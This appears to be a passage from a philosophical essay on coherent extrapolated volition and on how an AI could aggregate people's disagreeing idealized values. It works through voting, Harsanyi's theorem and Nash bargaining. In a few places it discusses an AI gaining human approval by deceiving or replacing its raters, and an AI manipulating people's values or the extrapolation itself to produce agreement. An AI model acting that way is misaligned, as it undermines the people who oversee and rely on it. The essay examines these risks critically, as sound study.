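Two people who start with the same values could also end up with different ones. If a second man had exactly Giovanni's values, each man would have three possible coherent results. That makes nine combinations, and the two men agree in only three of them. If each man's result were picked at random, they would disagree two times out of three.

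It therefore matters whether convergence means that people *could* agree after idealization or that they *would*. Giovanni and Clara could agree, but it isn't true that they would. Someone who wants more agreement might propose that when a person has several coherent results, we should use the one closest to other people's. Giovanni could object that the result in which he buys his suit is just as coherent. The proposal reveals nothing more about what he cares about, and it treats agreement as a reason to choose one version of him over another, a reason he may not accept.

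People may also disagree about how much to idealize. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that someone who is unsure of her values has a lot to gain from further reflection, while someone with firm convictions could lose something she thinks is worth fighting for. If Rosa is already devoted to strangers, she has good reason to refuse a procedure that begins with the novel, and an egoist could have equally good reason to refuse one that begins with the memoir. They would then disagree about which book to read first for much the same reasons that they disagree about values.

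## How extrapolated volition proposals handle people who do not agree

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a superintelligent AI should do if its builders ever learn to give it a goal reliably. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that programmers shouldn't write their own moral principles into such an AI. He guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong, and he thought programmers deserved no bigger say than anyone else. He wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. He expected people to disagree with one another and with themselves, so he also had to say what the AI should do when they did.

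### What the AI would extrapolate

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and says that his volition is for box B. For humanity as a whole, he asks what people would wish for under four conditions:

1. They knew more. Fred would then ask for box B.
2. They thought faster, which also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week's thought.
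3. They were more the people they wished they were.
4. They had grown up farther together. The AI would model how people influence one another, not what each would become alone in a padded cell.

The third condition deals with conflicts inside a person. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but rationalizes the murder as a way to protect other people. Fred also believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

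People's wishes would also determine how the procedure works. Before working out what Fred wants, the AI would find out which of his desires he wants it to count. Humanity's extrapolated wishes could also rewrite the procedure or replace it with something else. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an initial dynamic, or starting procedure, and doesn't claim to know what would replace it.

### Spread, muddle and distance

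Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far the AI can trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. You would readily agree with a short-distance wish, you would need long education and argument before a medium-distance wish seemed obvious, and you couldn't understand a long-distance one.

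Giovanni's views about the drowning child and the distant child are muddled as long as he holds all three of his judgments. They are also spread once we ask which judgment he would give up. Galaxy Joe's wish for light bouncing between mirrors is at a long distance from ordinary Joe.

Wishes cohere when many people strongly agree, their wishes are neither muddled nor spread, and there is no strong disagreement. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%, although he gives no formula for comparing them.

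He also makes it easier for the AI to stop things than to start them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks the AI should probably prevent people from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but he doesn't think it should encourage us to fill our lives with cheesecake.

Where people's wishes don't cohere, the AI would leave the matter open for people to decide later. If it found so much spread and muddle that it couldn't tell what humanity wanted, it would call a programmer or shut down safely. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be nothing humanity wants in this sense. He would allow a small search for a definition that produces coherence, by varying how far the AI extrapolates and trying one other order of evaluation. If that didn't work, he would let the project fail.

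These rules stop the AI from inventing a consensus, but doing nothing still favors one side. Suppose half of humanity would come to share Nora's view that they should give up meat, and the other half would come to agree with Felix that species matters. An AI that did nothing would leave the animals on the farms, so Felix's half would get what it wanted.

Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that some of these rules might not belong in the starting procedure. He noticed that compromise is itself a rule, and that it would be almost impossible to abolish if people had to compromise to do so. He now wanted a strong enough win to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. This makes the programmers' mistakes easier to correct but gives dissenters less protection.

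### What Yudkowsky has written since

Yudkowsky still defends CEV, but his later account of it, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends it only for a second AI, after a more limited one has removed the immediate danger. In *AGI Ruin*, which he wrote in 2022 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he says that human values are too complicated to teach an AI correctly on the first attempt.

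In *Aligned to whom?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for their 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat the question of whose values to use as a distraction for now. They argue that nobody can yet give an AI any particular goal, and that governments that see superintelligence as a prize will race to build it. They still offer CEV as their attempt at an answer. They would extrapolate the volition of all living humans because they think people who disagree could most easily settle on that group, though they don't consider it ideal. Where people disagree about fundamentals, the AI would look for shared principles for handling the disagreement.

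On Arbital, Yudkowsky compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree to let experiments decide. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because the electron has the same mass whatever the scientists believe, while on a Humean view there is no such independent fact about what everyone should value. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that all humans have the same underlying moral questions in mind. But he points out that Alice would struggle to persuade Carol and Dennis that the AI should follow her extrapolated wishes instead of Bob's, so they all have some reason to settle for extrapolating everyone's wishes.

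### What CEV adds to Street's idealization

Street asks what follows from each person's values, and she never has to combine the answers. CEV has to produce something one AI can act on, so it matters a great deal whether extrapolation makes people's values converge.

Yudkowsky's first two conditions are close to Street's own corrections. Knowing where the diamond is and seeing a simpler way to the banana both help people get what they already want, while the other two conditions can change what they want.

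In Fred's case Street could reach the same verdict as Yudkowsky, if Fred holds his belief about hatred more deeply than his wish to kill Steve. But the third condition gives special authority to people's wishes about what sort of person to be, and not everybody wishes to be kinder. A landlord might be ashamed of his soft heart and wish he could evict families without losing sleep. Extrapolating that wish would make him harsher. Yudkowsky doubts that most people lack any wish to be nicer, but he admits this is only an intuition and calls it worthless as reasoning.

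Growing up together is a bigger departure from Street. Suppose Nora and Felix spend fifty imaginary years as neighbours. Felix helps look after Nora's dogs and comes to believe as firmly as she does that species makes no difference to whether suffering counts. They now agree about meat, but their agreement doesn't follow from what Felix values today. If he had lived next door to a butcher instead, he might have kept his old opinion. Growing up together could also make some people disagree more, because neighbours sometimes quarrel.

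Yudkowsky has a good reason for the condition, because people influence one another and many want to learn from others. If Felix would welcome what Nora teaches him, his own values support the change in his opinion. If he would regard it as corruption, the AI would be imposing Nora's view on him. People's own wishes are supposed to govern the extrapolation, so the AI should presumably then leave her influence out, but the two may go on disagreeing as a result.

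Yudkowsky also wants the extrapolation to include social forces that contribute to niceness, and he says it may leave out others, such as the most appealing trash-talk television show. If people's own wishes determine which forces to include, this is still a procedural idealization. If programmers chose the forces because they lead to niceness, they would be deciding in advance what people will come to value. Yudkowsky's later summary on Arbital lists more knowledge, more arguments, and better self-knowledge and self-control, but omits growing up together. That version is closer to Street's idealization and does less to bring people into agreement.

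### A coherent Caligula in the population

Extrapolation would leave Gibbard's Caligula almost unchanged. He has no errors to correct, his wishes aren't muddled, and he would readily agree with them if the AI explained them to him. He doesn't wish he were kinder, and if growing up among other people would soften him, he wouldn't want the AI to take that into account. By the 2004 proposal's measures, his volition is clearer than almost anyone else's.

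Caligula's wish for more suffering would still fail, because nearly everybody would oppose it. He could do more harm by objecting to other people's wishes. He would strongly oppose every measure that reduced suffering, and Yudkowsky makes it easier to counter coherence than to create it. When 10% of people counter 60%, each objector outweighs about six supporters. To block something that 8 billion people wanted, Caligula would have to outweigh all of them. He could do that only if there were no limit to how much a strong wish can count, and Yudkowsky doesn't say whether there is one.

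Bargaining could give people like Caligula more power. On Arbital, Yudkowsky discusses Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, which Bostrom designed for people who are unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory has limited influence, much of which can be used on the decisions that matter most under that theory. Applied to people, the model should help a minority that cares strongly about animals, since most people would gain little from hurting animals. But in Bostrom's original proposal, the parties bargain under the prospect of a lottery that could make any one of them dictator. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing how much this helps people who sincerely want others to suffer.

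Suppose an ordinary person values a good future at 1, an empty one at 0, and hell at −100. If 1% of people would create hell, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to everyone else, slightly less than an empty future. The 1% can therefore demand every resource in the universe in return for hurting nobody, and the rest would do better to accept.

A smaller group could demand less. If the value of a good future is proportional to the resources that ordinary people keep, the results are as follows:

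| Share who would create hell | Value of the lottery to everyone else | Share of resources they would give up to avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −0.01 | All of them |
| 0.5% | 0.495 | 50.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.899 | 10.1% |
| One person in 8 billion | Almost 1 | About one part in 80 million |

A single Caligula gets very little in this model, unless the hell he would create is billions of times as bad as a good future is good. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably clever enough to implement CEV.

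An offer of resources would also appeal only to a Caligula who has other interests. The Caligula who tortures for fun might accept palaces across a few galaxies instead. Gibbard's Caligula wants only what causes suffering, but he might settle for victims whom the other parties don't care about.

### A selfish majority

Yudkowsky had already imagined such victims in 2004. In his scenario, only 20% of people are nice after extrapolation, and the other 80% care only about themselves. The majority might adopt a rule that anyone with computing power can use it however they like, including to create conscious beings and torture them. The majority would lose nothing by this, so the rule would pass, and Caligula would get his victims without persuading anybody that suffering is good. The majority might also exclude the 20% from later decisions, or make sure they grew up selfish too.

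Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility". He refuses to write a ban into the starting procedure, because he thinks programmers who adjust CEV to make it come out right may as well abandon it. But he would let them switch the AI off before it started, or appoint what he calls a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, they could start again from something else, such as an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. He suggests a limit of three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes would give the programmers about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future.

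On Arbital he proposes a more elaborate safeguard:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes.
2. It separately extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to the project. These can only accept or reject the first result.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
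4. The contributors' extrapolated wishes accept or reject the new result. If they reject this one too, the AI shuts down.

Step 3 would remove Caligula. Yudkowsky's justification is that someone who thinks it is all right to act unilaterally can't object when others unilaterally remove him. This is a good answer to anyone who complains of unfairness, though it doesn't show that Caligula has contradicted himself, because he never claimed that everyone may act as he does. But the contributors need only a justification they can give to other people, not Caligula's agreement.

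The safeguard favours some idealized standpoints. Only the contributors have a veto, and step 3 imposes a concern for others that doesn't follow from Caligula's values. That makes the safeguard a substantive idealization in Sobel's sense, though a fairly modest one, since considerate people can still want very different things.

### Why include everyone

The programmers could leave Caligula out from the beginning, but they would then need a rule about whom to exclude. Yudkowsky tests such rules by asking what he would tell people whose values he hates. If al-Qaeda had programmers who could build a superintelligence and were afraid of making a mistake, he would advise them to extrapolate the volition of all humanity. He thinks they would give him the same advice, since they couldn't expect him to include only Muslims, and they would believe that people who knew more would accept Islam.

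Yudkowsky also considers Dennis, who thinks that he should own the world. Yudkowsky says he will delete the adviser's name from any advice before reading it, so Dennis has to recommend a general policy. This deals with Dennis but not with Gibbard's Caligula, because "Cause as much suffering as possible" names nobody, and Caligula would be happy for Yudkowsky to carry it out without him.

Another way to deal with disagreement is to give each person's extrapolated wishes authority only over that person. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because people couldn't use it to change the rules about how individuals affect one another. A collective procedure could later hand control to individuals, but he thinks an individual one could never become collective. He also worries that extrapolating a six-month-old's wishes alone might produce something very strange, because its mind may contain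 nothing that points towards becoming an ordinary adult.

A proposal to extrapolate everyone's volition has to define "everyone". On Arbital, Yudkowsky recommends including only people now alive, partly because the dead and other mammals can't withdraw their support from the project. He expects that if living people care about animals, they will protect them. A commenter replies that others could argue for weighting everyone who has ever lived equally, or for weighting people by their present influence. The commenter adds that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, although the proposal is meant to persuade people to cooperate.

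### Whether people's extrapolated wishes would agree

Much of this would matter less if most people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky expected knowledge and better thinking to remove some disagreements. He also suggested that hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. This is a reason to think extrapolation would favour peace more than politics does now. But people who act from love can also want incompatible things, like the two parents who want the same place in a lifeboat.

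Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, a 2024 essay, is more doubtful. Yudkowsky distrusts AI partly because he thinks value is fragile: an AI with slightly wrong values and enormous power could create a future with almost nothing worthwhile in it. His usual example of such a future is a universe full of paperclips. Carlsmith asks why this argument should apply only to AI. Put simply, it goes like this:

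1. Two sets of values can agree about familiar cases and disagree about extreme ones.
2. A very powerful agent that pursued its values as far as possible would create extreme cases.
3. A future that is ideal by one set of values could therefore be nearly worthless by the other.
4. People's values also differ from one another.

He borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines around San Francisco share a stretch of track, and a passenger travelling only along that stretch can take any of them. After the lines divide, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor, but they might do very different things with a whole universe. Even utilitarians could disagree with each other. Classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while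 negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, might prefer it empty.

Reflection might make these people's values converge again, but Carlsmith calls that a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He then follows the argument to the absurd conclusion that if only my values are safe, I should become dictator immediately, because reading a book or falling in love might change them slightly. He doesn't accept this, and he thinks a great many people would create a much better future than one full of paperclips. His point is that anyone who uses the argument against AI has to explain why it doesn't apply to people.

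A reader's comment in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* gives one reason to resist the argument. If adding powerful beings who don't share our values were bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. The commenter doubts that any of us would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. This seems right about people who share power and trade with one another, but it is less reassuring about a single agent that could decide everything, the case Carlsmith describes.

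CEV might avoid some of the danger because it needn't push anybody's values to an extreme. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want it to give civilization emergency first aid and leave the rest to them. On Arbital he says that nearly everyone might want the AI to stop people from being turned into paperclips, and that it shouldn't interfere with their pizza toppings. Small differences in values do little damage to such a limited project, but they would do more once people had to decide what to do with the galaxies.

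*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, is about whether society will aim for good futures in the long run. They had previously argued that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. They say this does not make a mostly great future very unlikely, because people might aim for one. Similarly, few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them.

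A badly designed aircraft crashes whatever its designer believes. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that reality corrects false beliefs in this way but doesn't correct a choice of ultimate goals, so an AI could arrive at many different sets of values through reflection. Carlsmith asks why the same isn't true of people, who start with more similar but not identical values.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, ask how far we can expect moral convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivational. Such convergence would require future decision-makers to avoid every major moral mistake and to want to act on their beliefs. Someone could meet the first condition but not the second, like a Caligula who accepted Parfit's view of agony and went on torturing people. If Street is right, "accurate" can only mean accurate by somebody's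 values. MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask how much groups with different moral views could achieve through compromise and trade if only some of them converged.

A developer could tell an AI to follow a universal ethics if there is one, and otherwise to follow any consensus that people would reach if their values were extrapolated. The developer would still have to say what the AI should do if there was neither. Any ideals the developer chose for that case would be its own, and people who didn't share them could fairly say that the AI favoured the developer's standpoint over theirs.

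### An AI that can change people's values

A quicker way to produce agreement is to change people until they agree. An AI powerful enough to carry out CEV could probably persuade most people to want most things, so if its goal was to do whatever people agreed on, it could succeed by manipulating them. Yudkowsky raises a related problem in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, warning that an AI trained on human approval could get it by deceiving or replacing the people who give it.

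CEV's definition rules out the crudest form of this because it refers to what existing people would want under the specified conditions, not what the AI has made them want. Fred's volition is for the diamond even if the AI could talk him into wanting an empty box. On Arbital, Yudkowsky rejects the simpler plan of predicting what people will think in a thousand years, partly because the AI would affect what they came to think.

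But an AI could also influence the extrapolation itself. Rosa becomes an altruist or an egoist depending on whether she reads the memoir or the novel first, so an AI that wanted more altruists could choose the order without telling her anything false. An honest AI would try both orders and report a large spread. Rosa would then have no settled volition on the matter, and the AI would have less agreement to act on.

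Real people would also go on living with the AI after it started to act. Yudkowsky expected their direct votes to replace extrapolation as they became wiser, but by then the AI's rules might have been shaping them for decades. In 2004 he recognized a similar problem, that CEV has to predict what people will value when its own decisions are among the main causes of those values. He was still working out how to keep this from becoming an infinite regress. He also wanted the AI not to reveal its reasoning, because people who could consult their extrapolated wishes might stop inventing philosophies of their own. That would limit one kind of influence, but an AI that ended ageing would still change what people wanted.

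If an AI gradually teaches everyone to love living under its rules, Street's view makes it difficult to say afterwards what went wrong. A woman who values her independence has reason to prevent this. But if it happens anyway, her grandchildren's reasons will follow from the values the AI has given them, so they may have no reason to object.

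## Whether a compromise avoids choosing between standpoints

Suppose an AI works out everyone's idealized values honestly, without steering anybody, and people still disagree. If its builders tell it to act on one group's values, everybody else can complain that it favours that group. A compromise seems fairer because it takes account of everyone, but the many ways to compromise can lead to different decisions.

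### One piece of land and three policies

An AI can clean up some polluted land and then follow one of three policies. Policy X turns it all into pasture, Y makes it half pasture and half woodland, and Z makes it all woodland. Two people, A and B, keep sheep, and a third, C, cares about wild birds. All three people have already corrected their mistakes, and each scores the policies by their own idealized values.

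| Policy | A | B | C | Total | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X (pasture) | 10 | 7 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Y (half and half) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Z (woodland) | 4 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 4 |

Four common rules give four different results:

- Pairwise majority puts the policies to a vote two at a time. X beats both Y and Z by two votes to one.
- The rule that picks the highest total picks Z.
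- The rule that picks the best worst-case score picks Y, because nobody gets less than 5.
- Unanimity ranks one policy above another only if all three people prefer it, so it ranks none of these above another.

Builders who promise only to compromise therefore haven't said what their AI will do. Each rule reflects a different idea of fairness. Majority voting gives everyone an equal say, the total takes account of how much people care, and the worst-case rule protects whoever would do worst. A, B and C may disagree about these ideas as well.

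Two of the rules also depend on the scale we use for C's scores. Suppose we halve them, so that C gives X 0, Y 2.5 and Z 5. C still cares about birds just as much. But X now has the highest total, with 17 to Z's 13, and Z has the best worst-case score, with 4 to Y's 2.5. Adding a temperature in Celsius to one in Fahrenheit has the same problem.

Deciding who gets a score can matter more than choosing a rule. If C is left out, all four rules pick X, because A and B both prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and the decision looks like a consensus. C might be a foreigner, a child, someone not yet born or, if animals count, one of the birds.

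### Why Street's view supplies no common scale

Street can say that Beth's wish to live is deeper than her wish for chili. This doesn't tell us whether Beth wants to live more than Alex wants to smoke, since the two wishes belong to different people's webs of values. We don't need that comparison to work out what Beth has reason to do, but an AI that adds up people's scores does need it.

The claim that C's 10 is worth as much as A's 10 is normative if we use it to decide what happens to the land. On Street's view, it is then true only if it follows from somebody's standpoint. It might follow from A's standpoint but not from C's, and there is no standpoint outside all of them from which to settle the matter.

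We could instead rescale everyone's scores so that each person's worst policy gets 0 and their best gets 1. X then wins with a total of 2, while Y and Z get 1 each. But this treats a person who barely cares about the land the same as someone whose livelihood depends on it. The rescaled scores would also change if somebody added a fourth, terrible policy to the list.

People often compare what matters to one person with what matters to another. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who finds a mask inconvenient and someone else who will fall severely ill without that precaution. Almost everybody would give more weight to avoiding the illness. Tan and colleagues say such comparisons need a further normative justification. A Humean can supply one wherever nearly everyone's own values support the comparison. This may work for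 masks and illness, but A, B and C are unlikely to agree about how many sheep are worth a woodland full of birds.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that anyone who accepts a few plausible conditions has to add up people's scores in some way. Applied to an AI, the conditions are roughly these:

1. Each person's preferences between risky options are consistent, in the sense that they satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. We can then represent person *i*'s preferences by a utility function, U*ᵢ*, and person *i* always prefers the option with the higher average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.
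2. The AI's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the AI.
4. Everyone has the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

It follows that the AI's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The weights are fixed numbers that don't depend on the outcome x. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, his Tanner Lectures at Berkeley, Gibbard (2006) illustrates how risk gives us numbers for one person's preferences. Suppose you would cross the street for a chocolate bar if the chance of a car killing you were one in a million, but not if it were any higher. Then the bar is worth a millionth as much to you as staying alive. This measures the chocolate against your own life, but it doesn't give us a way to measure your life against anyone else's.

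The theorem rules out Y for the land if the scores measure what A, B and C would risk and the AI can use a lottery with a 40% chance of X and a 60% chance of Z. The lottery gives A an average score of 6.4, B 5.2 and C 6, so all three prefer it to Y. An AI that chooses Y over the lottery goes against everyone's wishes, and no set of positive weights can put Y at the top.

The choice between X and Z therefore depends on the weights, which the theorem does not determine. If A and B each have a weight of 1, Z wins when C's weight is above 0.9 and X wins when it is below. Halving C's scores has the same effect as halving C's weight, so weighting everyone equally means nothing without a common scale for their scores.

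Someone who favours Y could reject the third condition. Once the AI holds the lottery, C may be left with nothing, and someone who cares how things turn out might think good odds beforehand don't make up for this. Tan and colleagues also reject the theorem's starting point, because they think rational agents needn't satisfy the axioms and people often can't rank two very different options. These are reasons to doubt that the AI must add up scores, but they don't show what it should do with the land.

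Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He imagined someone choosing without knowing who she would be, with an equal chance of being anyone. She would want the highest average, so she would choose Z, which averages 6, over X (about 5.7) and Y (5). But to calculate these averages, she must already be able to compare being A with being C.

### Bargaining and what happens without an agreement

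The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that needs no common scale. Each person's fallback is what they would get if there were no agreement. We multiply together everyone's gains over their fallbacks and pick the policy with the largest product. Halving C's scale halves every product, so the rule still selects the same policy.

Suppose the land stays polluted and useless unless A, B and C agree, so the fallback is (0, 0, 0). If they can choose only among the three policies, without lotteries, the products are 0 for X, 125 for Y and 160 for Z, and Nash's rule picks Z. Suppose instead that A and B already graze a few goats there, so the fallback is (3, 3, 0). The products become 0, 20 and 10, and the rule picks Y. A and B do better because they have less to lose if the talks fail, even though their views of the three policies haven't changed.

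For an AI that affects everyone, the fallback might be the world without the AI, what each side could win in a fight, or an equal division of resources. People will disagree about which is right, since each would give them a different share.

Gibbard shows that we can't avoid this problem by saying that nobody may be sacrificed for anybody else. He imagines one arrangement in which Ida's life scores 9 and Jay's scores 1, and another in which Ida's scores 5 and Jay's scores 3. Moving from the first to the second sacrifices Ida for Jay, and the reverse move sacrifices Jay for Ida, so we have to choose a starting point before we can say who is being sacrificed.

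He adds that our sense of the right starting point is unreliable. In experiments, people given either a coffee mug or a chocolate bar wouldn't swap it for the other. A and B may likewise feel entitled to their goats only because they already have them.

### Gibbard's case for sharing an aim

So far, compromise looks like just another way of choosing between people's standpoints. Gibbard gives the best reason to think it can be more than this. He takes up Scanlon's ideal of terms that nobody could reasonably reject, and asks what those terms would be like when people have different aims.

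He begins with two fathers on opposite banks of a river where two canoes have capsized. There are two children in each canoe, and each father's own children are in the one farther from him. Each father has time to save either both of the nearer children or one of his own. If each puts his own children first, each loses a child. If each saves as many children as he can, nobody drowns. Caring only about their own children therefore makes it harder for both fathers to save them.

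He then generalizes the example:

1. Under any workable agreement, each person pursues some consistent set of goals.
2. If the agreement lets people's goals differ, then in some situations they will all do worse, by their own goals, than they could have done.
3. They could all have done better by agreeing on one set of goals for everyone to pursue.
4. Anyone could therefore reasonably reject the agreement that kept their goals separate.

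The argument is a good answer to the assumption that a single target must mean one side has won. Each father can still love his own children more than other people's, and he agrees to save the nearer children because the agreement protects his own.

However, the fathers' situations are identical, so it is obvious how much weight each child should get. A, B and C want different things, and many shared aims would be better for all of them than leaving the land polluted. Gibbard admits he doesn't know how to choose among these aims.

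He also shows why imagining that we don't know who we will be may not help. Suppose 4 of Ida's 9 points under the less equal arrangement come from the big funeral she wants. Jay sees no value in a big funeral, even for someone who wants one. If Ida had an equal chance of being either person, she would give the less equal arrangement an average of 5 points and the other 4. Jay would leave out the funeral and give them 3 and 4. Whichever arrangement they end up with, one of them would not have agreed to it.

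Gibbard suggests that Ida and Jay might agree to count a funeral as good for people who cared about it while they were alive. Or society could give both of them money and opportunities, and Ida could pay for her own funeral. That is a sensible solution for funerals, because Jay can ignore Ida's. But it wouldn't settle what to do with the land, since sheep and birds need the same field.

People might also not keep the agreement. A father who can see his own daughter in the water may be unable to leave her there, whatever he promised, and the other father knows this. Gibbard mostly assumes that everyone will keep the agreement. An AI could make this assumption more realistic, since two fathers who sent a rescue machine wouldn't have to trust each other. But they would have to let the machine carry on while it passed one of their own children to reach two others.

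Caligula would gain little from such an agreement. Gibbard counts something as a person's interest only if it has moral weight because of how it relates to that person and gives him in particular a reason to want others to promote it. The agony happens to the victims, so it counts against torture, and Caligula's wish for it hardly counts as an interest of his. Caligula could reply that he never wanted to live on terms everyone could accept, and the lectures are openly addressed to people who do.

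### Gabriel's principles for people who stay different

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, thinks the task of AI builders is to find fair principles for AI that people can accept without adopting a common aim or agreeing about morality. Even builders who had discovered the true moral theory couldn't expect to convince everyone of it by evidence and argument. If they built it into a powerful AI anyway, he thinks they could end up dominating the people who rejected it.

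He looks at three ways to find such principles. One is what John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, some because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights prevent a lot of harm. This suits Street's view well, because the principle only has to follow from each person's own standpoint, so people don't need to share a scale or have the same deepest values.

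People agree most readily on principles that give little guidance. Gabriel says that rights against being harmed have wide support but leave many choices open, while rights to goods and services would guide an AI more but have less support. A, B and C can all agree that nobody should pollute the land again and still disagree about the sheep. Gabriel also discusses a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they were converging on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But the documents differed about what the principles meant and whom they applied to. Private industry had produced the largest share of them, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

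Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel tentatively suggests that they might insist on the greatest benefit for the worst off. With only three policies to choose from, that would favour Y. Harsanyi's version favours Z, so people who agree to use a veil of ignorance still have to decide what the person behind it is like.

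People could also vote on the principles. Voting gives the result a legitimacy that hypothetical agreement lacks, because people have actually endorsed it. But somebody has to decide who votes and how to count the votes, and Gabriel recognizes that this could lead to a regress.

He wants the process to include everyone who is willing to cooperate. Rawls's grass-counter could join, and nobody would have to decide whether counting grass is worthwhile. Caligula would join only if he thought it would help him hurt people, so the others could leave him out without proving that his values are incoherent.

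A more ordinary person, such as someone who sincerely believes that one caste should rule over the others, might also object. Gabriel relies on theories that start from the conviction that people are free and equal, so this person could complain that the process assumes he is wrong from the beginning. His complaint would be accurate, but a process that assumed caste rule was right would do more harm to everyone else.

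### Acting only where everyone agrees

The builders could tell the AI to make a change only if everyone's idealized values support it, rather than give it a complete set of values. This rule is stricter than the one Yudkowsky proposes.

If the land is useless to everybody, Y and Z would both be better for all three people. But A and B prefer Y, and C prefers Z. If the AI waits until they agree on one, the land will stay polluted, which they all think is worse than either policy. To prevent this, the builders need a rule for choosing between changes that everyone would welcome, so they still face the problem they wanted to avoid.

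The rule also favours people who like things as they are. If the land were already pasture, A and B could block any change, and C would get nothing. If it were already woodland, C could keep it that way.

The grass-counter might accept such a rule, especially if there were already plenty of lawns when it was adopted. Caligula would be delighted by it because he could veto every reduction in suffering, which gives everyone else a good reason to refuse the rule or exclude him from it.

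### Separate systems for separate people

Each person could have an AI that serves only that person. The grass-counter's AI could find him new parks, and Ida's could plan her funeral. Tan and colleagues think little is lost by this arrangement when the systems have little effect on other people, because those who can't agree miss only the benefits of working together.

Somebody would still have to decide how much land and computing power each system gets, and what counts as an effect on others. For example, A's sheep will eat the young trees that C's birds need. Tan and colleagues accept that when one person's system seriously harms others, disagreement could lead to destructive conflict or exploitation.

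The case of the two fathers shows that separate systems can be wasteful even when nobody wants to hurt anyone. Suppose each father owns a rescue machine that serves only him. Each machine goes past the two nearer children to save one of its owner's, and each father loses a child. To save all four, the machines would have to agree to work together, and in less symmetrical cases they would also need a way to divide the benefits.

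Caligula wouldn't accept a system that couldn't affect other people, because everything he wants involves doing things to them. He might change his mind if he could use it to create new conscious beings and torture them. The builders would therefore have to decide who counts as another person, and they couldn't leave that to each owner's values.

### Standards for particular roles

Tan and colleagues propose that an AI should follow standards suited to its role instead of trying to satisfy people's preferences. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should do what a good assistant does. They think developers already do something like this. When people rate a chatbot's answers during training, they usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or true, rather than state what they want for themselves.

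On their account, a good assistant doesn't claim to be certain what somebody wants. It leaves hard choices to the person, respects the values behind that person's requests and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people and might refuse to help hurt them. The people an AI affects would negotiate its standards, which could differ between systems.

It should be easier to agree on a few rules than on a way to rank every possible outcome. A, B and C might accept a rule that an AI managing land must leave everyone with something, which would exclude X without anyone comparing scores. A and B would give up their favourite policy, but they might want the same protection when the next decision concerns C's land. All three would still have to choose between Y and Z.

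If negotiations fail, Tan and colleagues suggest using the standards that people would have agreed to. But what people would have agreed to depends on what they could have got without an agreement, as in Nash's rule. They discuss requiring that everyone gain compared with a fair starting position, but are more drawn to a stronger requirement, that developers be able to justify the standards to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Under either requirement, somebody has to decide what is fair or reasonable.

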